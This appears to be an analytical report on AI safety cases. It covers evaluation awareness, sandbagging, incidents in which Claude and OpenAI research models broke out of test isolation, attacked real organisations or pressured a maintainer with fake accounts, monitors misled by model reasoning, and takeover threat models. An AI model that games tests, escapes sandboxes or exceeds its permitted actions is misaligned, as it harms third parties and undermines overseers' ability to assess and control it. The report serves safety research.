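Suppose that one model in ten has a dangerous flaw and that an audit never raises a false alarm. If auditors catch 90% of natural flaws, as they do with planted ones, a model that passes has about a 1% chance of being flawed. If they catch only 20% of natural flaws, the chance is about 8%, only slightly below the 10% chance before the audit.

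A planted flaw may be harder to find than a natural one if researchers have worked to conceal it, as with Haiku 3.5. But it may be easier to find because deliberate training can make a flaw strong and consistent, and because researchers can plant only flaws they have thought of. The few known cases of natural flaws are discouraging. Staff discovered Mythos Preview's most worrying early behaviour by using the model, and pre-release audits did not reveal how badly some Claude models would behave in cybersecurity exercises in 2026. Those cases are not a fair sample because nobody counts the flaws that auditors caught and developers fixed before release.

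### When a model recognizes the test

The main objection to stress tests is that a model may recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how such a model can sandbag or act safer and more cooperative than it is.

Hobbhahn, in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, recalls first seeing unprompted remarks about being tested from Claude Sonnet 3.7, in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases, and reports a later figure of 20.6%. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An auditor would therefore have had very few transcripts without that thought. The figures from the two sources don't show a trend, because the tests differed and considering a possibility is weaker than believing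 it.

Other developers have the same problem. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) summarizes a December report in which OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect. OpenAI therefore also monitors models during training and internal use, and uses auditing agents to look for misbehaviour. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

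A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to a safety case only if it changes what the model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. Fable 5.2, released about two months later, cheated in 34% without the line and 7% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took a couple of days and tested one wording change on one task.

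Even so, an effect of that size could ruin a test. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share $a$ of runs, misbehaves at rate $v$ when it suspects one and at rate $u$ when it does not. The test then measures

$$m = av + (1-a)u$$

Suppose the model suspects a test in 96% of runs ($a$), and misbehaves in 7% of those runs ($v$) and 34% of the others ($u$). The measured rate of misbehavior is then about 8%. If the model suspects nothing in real use, its true rate there is 34%. The developer could count only the runs without suspicion, but that leaves only 4% of the runs, and the model may have had suspicions in some of those that it didn't write down.

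A safety case therefore needs $u$ and $v$ as well as $a$. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 leaves out $u$ and $v$. Anthropic had an investigator model examine the internal state of Mythos 5.2 during audits. In 43% of transcripts, a judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema points out that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether those choices were better or worse than they would have been without that awareness. Without this information, a reader cannot tell how much to discount the good results.

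Models do not always behave better in evaluations than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents at OpenAI respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models they studied made the right decision less often in evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the evaluation's purpose moved its results substantially in opposite directions.

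The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a restriction that it would follow in deployment. This could also explain why one line affected Fable 5.2 so much, since the line mentioned measuring behaviour and so hinted at the test's purpose.

A test that makes a model look too dangerous is less of a problem for a safety case than one that makes it look too safe. But the first kind can still mislead a developer comparing two models. The newer model may seem better behaved only because it is better at guessing what the testers want.

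### Anthropic's replies and their limits

Anthropic accepts that Mythos Preview might have recognized its tests and behaved differently in them. Its main reply is that staff had also used the model for real work under monitoring. Anthropic calls this evidence inherently immune to the problem because the work was not a test the model could recognize. It admits that ordinary work is less varied and less adversarial than a test, and that it may not bring out behaviour that appears only in strange or extreme situations.

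For those situations, Anthropic relies on a method it calls realism steering. Researchers identify patterns in the model's internal activations associated with recognizing a test, weaken them, and rerun the tests to see whether behaviour gets worse. With Mythos Preview, this modestly increased cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, but had limited effect on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Anthropic takes this as some evidence that the model was not hiding serious misalignment behind good test behaviour, but has no direct evidence that the method would reliably reveal such misalignment.

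The auditor can also give the model real tools on isolated computers, sometimes with copies of Anthropic's own code and records of actual user sessions. Anthropic expects this to make tests more realistic, but it has not measured the gain and largely does not rely on it. It also did not use realism steering in these most realistic tests. Replaying conversations, as in OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, can also make a test harder to recognize.

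From this evidence, Anthropic concluded in April that the risk of evaluation awareness undermining its assessment was low. But monitored use is evidence about conditions that staff already work in, so this part of the argument relies on induction, which a stress test was supposed to go beyond. For other conditions, the conclusion depends mostly on steering, which Anthropic has not shown to work in this setting. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

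### When the simulation was real

In 2026, a set-up error in cybersecurity evaluations gave researchers evidence that no planned test could have provided. Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but the error had given it to them. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and disclosed in July that models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. It found a fourth incident in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

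In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code where outside computers installed it, and used what it gained to enter a real company's database. It kept describing the internet as a simulation. Anthropic at first took this to mean that the model had attacked real targets by mistake. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards an interpretation that let it continue.

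Researchers could not have reached this conclusion from a planned test. When a model says a planned test is simulated, it is right, so researchers cannot tell whether it would act the same way toward real people. In this incident, the model's claim that it was in a simulation was false, and researchers could compare that claim with the evidence the model had seen. They showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the computers' responses one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated only about 1% of them that way.

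They then edited the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and let the model continue from there. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that it might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from 11%, but acted much as before. When they stated plainly that the target was live on the public internet, the model stopped taking its original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated target.

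Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was forbidden reduced the share of continuations in which it touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. A summary of test results would have shown only that both models attacked. They need different remedies, because a clearer warning about permission would address the fault in Opus 4.7 but not the tendency of Mythos 5 to explain evidence away.

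The accident also exposed a weakness in Anthropic's monitoring. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the written reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as unreal. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

Before the accident, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted limits. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In all the harmful runs, the model had correctly described the situation as fake in some way. The new test can compare models under similar pressure, but it cannot reproduce the mistake that made the accident informative, in which the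 model took a real situation to be fake.

In October, Anthropic and AISI published separate investigations of another incident, this one from AISI's own testing. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organizations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. Anthropic has some evidence that training can help. A version of Mythos 5 trained on a broader set of exercises in respecting boundaries showed less biased reasoning than the released model, but those results also come from simulations.

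Earlier tests gave little warning of the problems with Mythos 5. Anthropic trained one version with a few of these exercises and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably made Mythos 5 unusually misaligned compared with later models.

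An accident is still poor evidence of how often a behaviour occurs. People study accidents because something went wrong, and these models had been told to break into computers and were running without their usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. A developer also cannot responsibly repeat the accident to collect more data.

AISI came closest to doing so, because it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for cybersecurity tests, as it then normally did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 runs out of 43 in which the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people or organizations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most serious run, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to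 press the maintainer to accept it. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted, and it no longer allows internet access by default. This protects outsiders, but a model that notices it has no internet access has one more reason to suspect a test.

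## Limiting the claim to tested conditions

If none of the three warrants is good enough for the intended setting, a developer can narrow its claim. It argues only that the system is safe in the conditions it has tested, keeps the system within them, and writes a new safety case before changing them. The company with the chat assistant would first release the successor as another chat assistant, with a person reading each answer. Next it might let the model run code in a sandbox for ten minutes at a time, and allow longer jobs only after studying the short ones.

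A safety case's scope of applicability is the set of models, uses and conditions it covers. Claims within that scope still require some inductive reasoning, because next month's conversations are never quite the same as last month's, but they require much less extrapolation from the evidence. The drawback is that the developer delays or gives up the uses for which it built the new model.

### Operating limits for self-driving vehicles

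Makers of self-driving vehicles have developed this method in the most detail. A robotaxi company declares an operational design domain, such as the mapped streets of one city at up to 45 miles per hour without snow, and its safety case covers only those conditions. The vehicle must also detect when it is about to leave them and then slow down, pull over or hand over control, because declaring a limit doesn't protect passengers if the car keeps driving into a snowstorm.

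The developer can also be wrong about conditions inside the limits. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, therefore recommends attaching safety performance indicators to the claims in a case. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold shows that a particular claim is false. Suppose a case includes the claim that the cars overlook a nearby pedestrian at most once in a million encounters. If the logs show 20 such failures in a million, the claim is false, even if every pedestrian crossed safely. The developer then has to correct the car or the case, and it learns this long before it could have by counting deaths.

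### Dynamic safety cases

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) applies these ideas to AI. In other industries, engineers typically write a safety case before deployment and seldom revise it, partly because revising one by hand is slow and expensive. Safety cases for frontier models need more frequent revision because the models, their surroundings and knowledge of their risks change quickly. The paper proposes combining the indicators from UL 4600 with arguments written in a form that software can check. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the software can identify the claims that depend on it, and people decide what to do about them.

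One demonstration of the system uses a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. Suppose a case built on this template claims that the model can solve no more than 10% of a set of proxy tasks, and the model solved 2% in the developer's tests. A year later, outside researchers publish a tool that lets the model solve 15%. The system would mark the claim about the proxy tasks as false, then the claim that the model cannot carry out a serious attack, and finally the claim that the model is safe to sell. Without links between test results and claims, one team might have the new result while another kept citing the old case.

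This works when the warning comes well before the harm. Hacking skill can rise for months before anyone uses it in a serious attack, so measuring it regularly gives people time to respond. An updated case is of little use if the first sign of trouble is the disaster itself. Cârlan and colleagues accept that the original argument still has to be right, particularly for the most severe risks.

### What Anthropic's reports cover

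Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4 lists 13 assumptions, each with examples of events that would cast doubt on it. Six are paraphrased below, each with a note on whose actions could cause the event.

| Assumption | Event that would reopen the report | Whose actions |
|---|---|---|
| Every widely used model has had an alignment audit | A newly finetuned model goes into broad use | Anthropic's |
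| The audit can find dangerous goals | A study produces a model that gets past every audit method and could still do serious harm | Researchers' |
| Better reasoning has not made the audit unreliable | A model's reasoning improves by three months' worth of progress at the early-2025 pace | Anthropic's |
| Many people can see what the model does | Fewer than 25 technical staff can see its behaviour in a sensitive setting | Anthropic's |
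| People take part in critical safety work | Models do nearly all of it and no expert routinely reviews it closely | Anthropic's |
| No major government relies heavily on Claude for high-stakes decisions | Credible reports show a government where Claude is deployed relying on any language model this way | Governments' |

Because these limits are so specific, an outsider can tell when the report no longer applies. They are also tight enough that, if models kept improving at the early-2025 pace, the report could cover new models for only about three months without further investigation.

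Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.1 against all 13 assumptions and concluded that the report covered it. Anthropic had built the model to behave much like Opus 4, and a shorter audit found no major new concerns. For six of the assumptions, Anthropic says only that releasing Opus 4.1 does not change them. This is a fair answer about its own security, but one of the six is about governments. A government could come to depend on Claude without any new release, and Anthropic would have to learn of this from someone else.

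The report excluded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 because of their evaluation awareness and Sonnet 4.5's additional capabilities. Anthropic had already released both models when it finished the report, so limiting the claim did not restrict their use. This broke no rule, because the report was a pilot and Anthropic had assessed the two models separately. But if safety cases are to decide what a company may release, the company has to withhold any model outside the scope until a new case covers it.

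In its April 2026 update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic repeated that its findings do not "trivially extend" to similar later models. It replaced the earlier list with a statement that it would probably redo the analysis for any new training run that could plausibly change its conclusion. This leaves more room for judgement, which may suit a company that cannot foresee every relevant change, but makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a new analysis is due. The update excludes risks from external use because Anthropic had not released the model generally, so a general release would require a new argument.

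A developer can also limit a claim to models up to a set level of capability. In May, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. This reasoning works well for claims about what a model cannot do, but less well for claims about its aims, since a weaker model with different finetuning may have worse aims. Limiting a claim this way also doesn't make it true. METR found that the evidence did not adequately support the February claim about automated research, even though that claim covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models.

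### From research to release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, covers the document in detail.

| Stage | Conditions | Main protections |
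|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and use in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, with access to the internet, Slack and OpenAI's source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Many more users, tasks and settings, including people trying to do harm | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

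OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. A research model may not have finished its safety training, and researchers sometimes use models on a larger scale than customers do, in one case setting 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem. Isolation protects much less once staff use a model outside the sandbox, so preventing harm depends more on alignment. OpenAI therefore tests alignment before that step, and watches how the model behaves in real jobs before deciding on release. Ordinary staff use doesn't show well how a model responds to attackers, so before release OpenAI adds automated attacks and, for the most capable models, tests by outsiders.

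Some triggers apply at any stage. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said the company was strengthening its safeguards because of a security incident in July and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach "Critical" in cybersecurity. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for deployment and put its largest planned training run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold.

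Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under European rules, OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. Scheduled reviews are useful for catching changes that no predefined trigger covers, though six months is longer than the gap between many recent models.

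Moving in stages makes sense only if the early stages are safer. The July incident happened in the most restricted stage, during a cybersecurity evaluation. An internal research model got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model had used an internal software package service both to reach the internet and to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be separate.

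OpenAI rebuilt the isolation, but in September an agent exploited a misconfigured name server, which translates web addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the job stopped after two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers. Its monitoring can now stop a job automatically if a model reaches the internet, and staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The September breach did far less damage than the July one, which is some evidence that OpenAI had learned from it. But both breaches show that a developer can be wrong about which conditions its model is in.

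### Limits that nobody checks

A general-purpose model has no natural boundary of use like the road network of a self-driving car. The car can also detect snow, but a chat assistant cannot reliably detect from a message whether the sender will check the answer. In the pilot report, Anthropic acknowledged that software developers can connect Claude to powerful tools of their choice and will not always tell the company what those tools can do. An AI developer can enforce some limits itself, such as how long a job may run or which tools its own product includes, but it can only ask customers to respect others, such as having a competent person review the work.

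Even a small amount of use outside the limits can matter more than everything inside them. Let $o$ be the share of tasks outside the tested conditions, $h_{\text{in}}$ the rate of serious harm inside them and $h_{\text{out}}$ the rate outside. The overall rate is

$$(1-o)\,h_{\text{in}} + o\,h_{\text{out}}$$

Suppose serious harm occurs once in a million tasks inside the limits and once in a thousand outside. If 1% of tasks fall outside, the overall rate is about 11 in a million. The safety case would be correct about the conditions it covers, but the product would cause serious harm about 11 times as often as the case implies.

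Anthropic found a failure of this kind in its own safeguards. It runs classifiers, programs that block a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap the company disclosed in its August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors had no screening that could keep out someone who wanted such a weapon.

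The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so reviewers never saw the contractors' exchanges. An obvious safety indicator, the share of logged exchanges that the classifiers had checked, would have missed the problem. The contractors' exchanges would have been absent from both the numerator and the denominator, so the result could have been 100%. To find the gap, someone would have had to compare the logs with an independent count, such as the number of replies the servers had produced.

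Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' messages for harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 rated 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. That conclusion is reasonable given these findings, but it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the worst conversations.

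The discovery also casts doubt on limits that nobody has yet found to be broken. Anthropic said it pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Its February report had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and the company now rates the risk its models posed then as low instead of very low. An auditor who tested every safeguard in the February report could have missed the gap, because the report left out that part of the business.

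Outsiders have prompted some of these discoveries. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to contractors who had exploited a flaw to access models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview without its blocking biological classifiers. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, raises a similar problem with the cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models attacked real organizations. The earliest incident went undetected for about three months, and Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

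The best remedy is to make a limit hard to break by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls, still being built in August, to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Outside checks can also help. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes how California's frontier AI law lets companies design their own risk management but gives government bodies power to verify their claims. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Such assessors will be most useful if they can look for systems the company forgot to mention.

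### A condition that cannot be tested in advance

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that no sequence of careful steps can work. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that safety depends on how an AI behaves once it can overpower the people overseeing it. Every earlier experiment involves an AI that could not overpower them if it tried, and after that point nobody could correct a failure. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repair after launch.

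This argument holds even if models improve slowly, because one of them has to be the first that could seize power. A simulation can offer a model a chance to do so, but a model clever enough to succeed may recognize that the chance is fake. The argument also holds if the model was not lying in earlier tests. It may have behaved well because cooperation was the best way to get what it wanted, and greater power gives it options that no earlier model had. Operating limits help little, because they depend on people being able to enforce them, and an AI of this kind would take that ability away.

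If the decisive condition can never be tested in advance, a developer that claims safety only in tested conditions should not enter it without some other reason to believe it is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares do not believe anyone has such a reason, and they call for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI.

OpenAI takes the opposite approach and lists "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles" among its principles in *How we think about safety and alignment*. Paul Christiano gave a more precise reply to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but argued that they can learn about it from earlier experiments and failures. Even if the critical case is new, many of its possible failures, such as reward hacking or deception, can occur earlier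 in models too weak to do lasting damage.

Recent events support Christiano on some kinds of failure. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and changed its isolation, monitoring and training schedule in response. Models that break rules to finish a task tend to do so before they are good at it, so people see them fail, but a model that holds back until it is sure of winning gives no such warning.

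How much developers can learn therefore depends partly on whether some dangerous models would act too soon. Suppose a developer builds 20 models with dangerous goals over several years, and each has an independent 10% chance of making a visible attempt while it is still too weak to succeed. There is an 88% chance that at least one reveals the danger. If each has only a 1% chance, that probability falls to 18%. Models from the same training process are probably similarly cautious, so seeing no attempts from 20 models is less reassuring than it would be if their chances were independent.

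The reply also works only if the steps are small. Anthropic's August 2026 report lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. If they do, the last model that people can safely learn from may be quite unlike the next one. Developers also have to be willing to stop when a step goes badly, even if a competitor keeps going.

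## How much a record of safe operation can prove

A developer that moves in small steps has to decide when a clean record is long enough to justify the next step. People disagree about whether past records are good evidence about new conditions, and those who doubt it would limit the claim to tested conditions. Reliability engineers have studied the question for decades, mostly for aircraft, nuclear plants and self-driving cars. They start with the easier case, in which nothing changes.

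### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same unknown chance $p$ of failing in every session, and that sessions don't affect one another. The chance of $n$ sessions without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. It shrinks as $p$ grows, and reaches 5% when

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

For small $p$, the natural logarithm of $1-p$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, a company that has seen 10 million sessions and no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10 million. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in that many sessions would be less than 5%.

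Now suppose the company lets its assistant run unattended, and 1% of future sessions are of this new kind. The record contains no such sessions, so by itself it cannot rule out a failure in every one of them. The upper limit on the overall failure rate becomes

$$0.99 \times \frac{3}{10^7} + 0.01 \times 1 \approx 1\%$$

The 1% limit is more than 30,000 times the old one. Nobody expects the assistant to fail in every session of the new kind, but that is because of other knowledge, such as how the model behaved in tests. Another 10 million ordinary sessions would leave the limit at 1%. About 43,000 sessions of the new kind without a failure would lower it to one in a million, though with 90% confidence instead of 95%, because two separate limits would both have to hold.

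Conditions absent from past deployment are hardly a problem if people keep using the product in the same way. A kind of session that makes up 1% of use would have appeared about 100,000 times in 10 million sessions. By the rule of three, a kind that never appeared in those sessions will probably make up less than 3 in 10 million future sessions, so it can add very little to the overall failure rate, however dangerous it is.

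Even under constant conditions, the sessions may not be independent. If 1,000 firms each repeat one job 10,000 times, and a job either always works or always fails, the company has seen only 1,000 independent trials, and the limit is 3 in 1,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes how more successes can eventually lower an assessor's confidence when the assessor has little other evidence and always assumes the worst. This can happen because a long run without failures might come from a system that is not quite good enough but whose successes tend to follow one another.

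### Failure rates too low to test

Safety-critical systems often need failure rates too low for testing to demonstrate. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Software that just meets this requirement runs for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Engineers testing one copy would wait, on average, more than a million years for the first failure, and 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

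Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also asked whether engineers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. Extrapolation can shorten testing only if people rely on the trend well beyond the data. Jones and colleagues do this when they forecast rare harmful answers from the riskiest queries in a small test.

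Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how long a clean record is likely to continue. If an assessor starts with no view about the failure rate and then sees $t_0$ hours without a failure, the chance of at least $t$ more clean hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, this probability is one half. A system that has run cleanly for a year has even odds of running cleanly for another year, and an assessor who wants even odds of a billion clean hours has to watch a billion clean hours first. For a 95% chance, $t$ can be at most a nineteenth of $t_0$. After 10 million clean sessions, the company could be 95% confident that roughly the next 526,000 would also be clean.

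Littlewood and Strigini applied similar reasoning to development methods. If a method has produced $n$ successful products out of $n$, and the assessor again starts with no view, the chance that the next one succeeds is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After five successes, the formula gives a 6/7 chance of another, which leaves a one in seven chance of failure. Anthropic's argument from earlier Claude models has this form, but Anthropic also has audits and knowledge of its training process, so 6/7 isn't an estimate for the next Claude. In one respect the formula gives too high a probability, because it assumes that the new product belongs to the same population as the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers have no measure of similarity for software. They ask whether an automatic landing system is similar to one that controls an aircraft throughout its flight, and if so, how similar.

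Self-driving cars face the same difficulty at a less extreme failure rate. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, the same figure the rule of three gives. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. At the time, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

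Less serious harm is easier to measure because it is more common. Drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million clean miles would be enough for a similar claim about injuries. A low injury rate is evidence of a low death rate only if the same faults cause both. For a frontier model, a clean record alone would have to last 30 million years to support the limit of one in ten million per year in the hypothetical safety case by Buhl and colleagues.

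AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so computing time limits them less than it limited Butler and Finelli. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini look back at their earlier paper and accept that fast computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the engineers can tell a right result from a wrong one. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed limits that later writers attributed to them, such as a failure probability of one in 10,000. The lowest failure rate an assessor can establish depends on the system, the amount of testing, and what else the assessor knows.

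### What an assessor has to believe beforehand

In Bayesian inference, an assessor combines this other knowledge with the record. The assessor first assigns a probability to every possible failure rate (the prior), then updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. Few assessors can justify a complete prior, and choosing one for mathematical convenience can make them overconfident.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to justify much less about the prior. The assessor considers every prior that fits the little they can justify, updates each one, and uses the worst result, as *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed an early form in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, for the simple case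 of an expert who makes a claim but is not certain of it.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, start from a single belief, the probability that the system has no dangerous fault at all. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure of this. The system has run cleanly for a year, and the assessor wants to know the chance of five more clean years at the same level of use. If there is a fault, its failure rate could be anything. A system that fails often would probably have failed already, and one that almost never fails would probably survive the next five years too. The worst case lies in between, at a rate that gives the faulty system a 70% chance of surviving one year and so a 12% chance of surviving six. The chance of five more clean years is then

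$$\frac{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.12}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.70} \approx 94\%$$

Every other failure rate gives a higher figure, so the assessor can rely on 94% without knowing anything more about the possible fault. Bishop and colleagues give the prior confidence that an assessor needs for various claims:

| Future use, as a multiple of past clean use | Prior needed to be 90% confident of no mishap | Prior needed for 95% | Prior needed for 99% |
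|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1% | 7% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 94% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

When a system will be used only a little longer, most of the confidence in its safety can come from its record. An assessor who initially gives the system only a 7% chance of being faultless can, given the record, be 95% confident that it will operate safely for a further period equal to 4% of its past use. For a further period 100 times as long as its past use, that initial chance has to be about as high as the confidence the assessor wants, so the record adds almost nothing.

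A strong prior can also reduce the mileage that self-driving cars need. If an assessor were already 90% confident that the cars were 100 times safer than the target, the required mileage would fall from 275 million to 69 million. That confidence has to come from something other than the driving record, such as a mechanistic argument or stress tests.

Nobody could credibly be 82% sure that a frontier model has no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars for ordinary roads, since these cars depend on machine learning. They suggest replacing the claim of "no fault" with a claim that the failure rate is too low to make much difference over the period being assessed. In their example, an assessor is 80% confident that a car will have at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. After one car has driven for a month, three cars can drive for the next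 month with 90% confidence that none will have an accident. This works for roughly the first million kilometres, over which the tolerated accident rate adds only about a 1% risk of an accident. Beyond that, the developer needs better evidence for the starting belief.

The starting belief may also be badly wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show how much this matters at the start of operation. Let $p_L$ be the probability that the claimed limit $q_L$ on the failure rate is correct, and $q_H$ the highest plausible rate if it isn't. The chance of an accident on the next use is at most

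$$p_L q_L + (1-p_L) q_H$$

If an assessor is 99% confident that the accident rate is within a limit of one in a billion, and the worst plausible rate is one in a thousand, the expected rate is about one in 100,000. Almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt, so a developer who improved the claimed limit to one in a trillion would gain almost nothing. Accident-free operation reduces the doubt slowly. An assessor with 80% confidence in a limit of one in 100,000 needs about 1,000 uses without an accident before the expected rate falls to one in 10,000.

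### Expanding use step by step

Test pilots make perhaps a thousand flights before an airliner is certified, while a successful type may go on to make hundreds of millions. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that the test flights can be enough, because regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they support confidence in the next six, when the fleet is larger.

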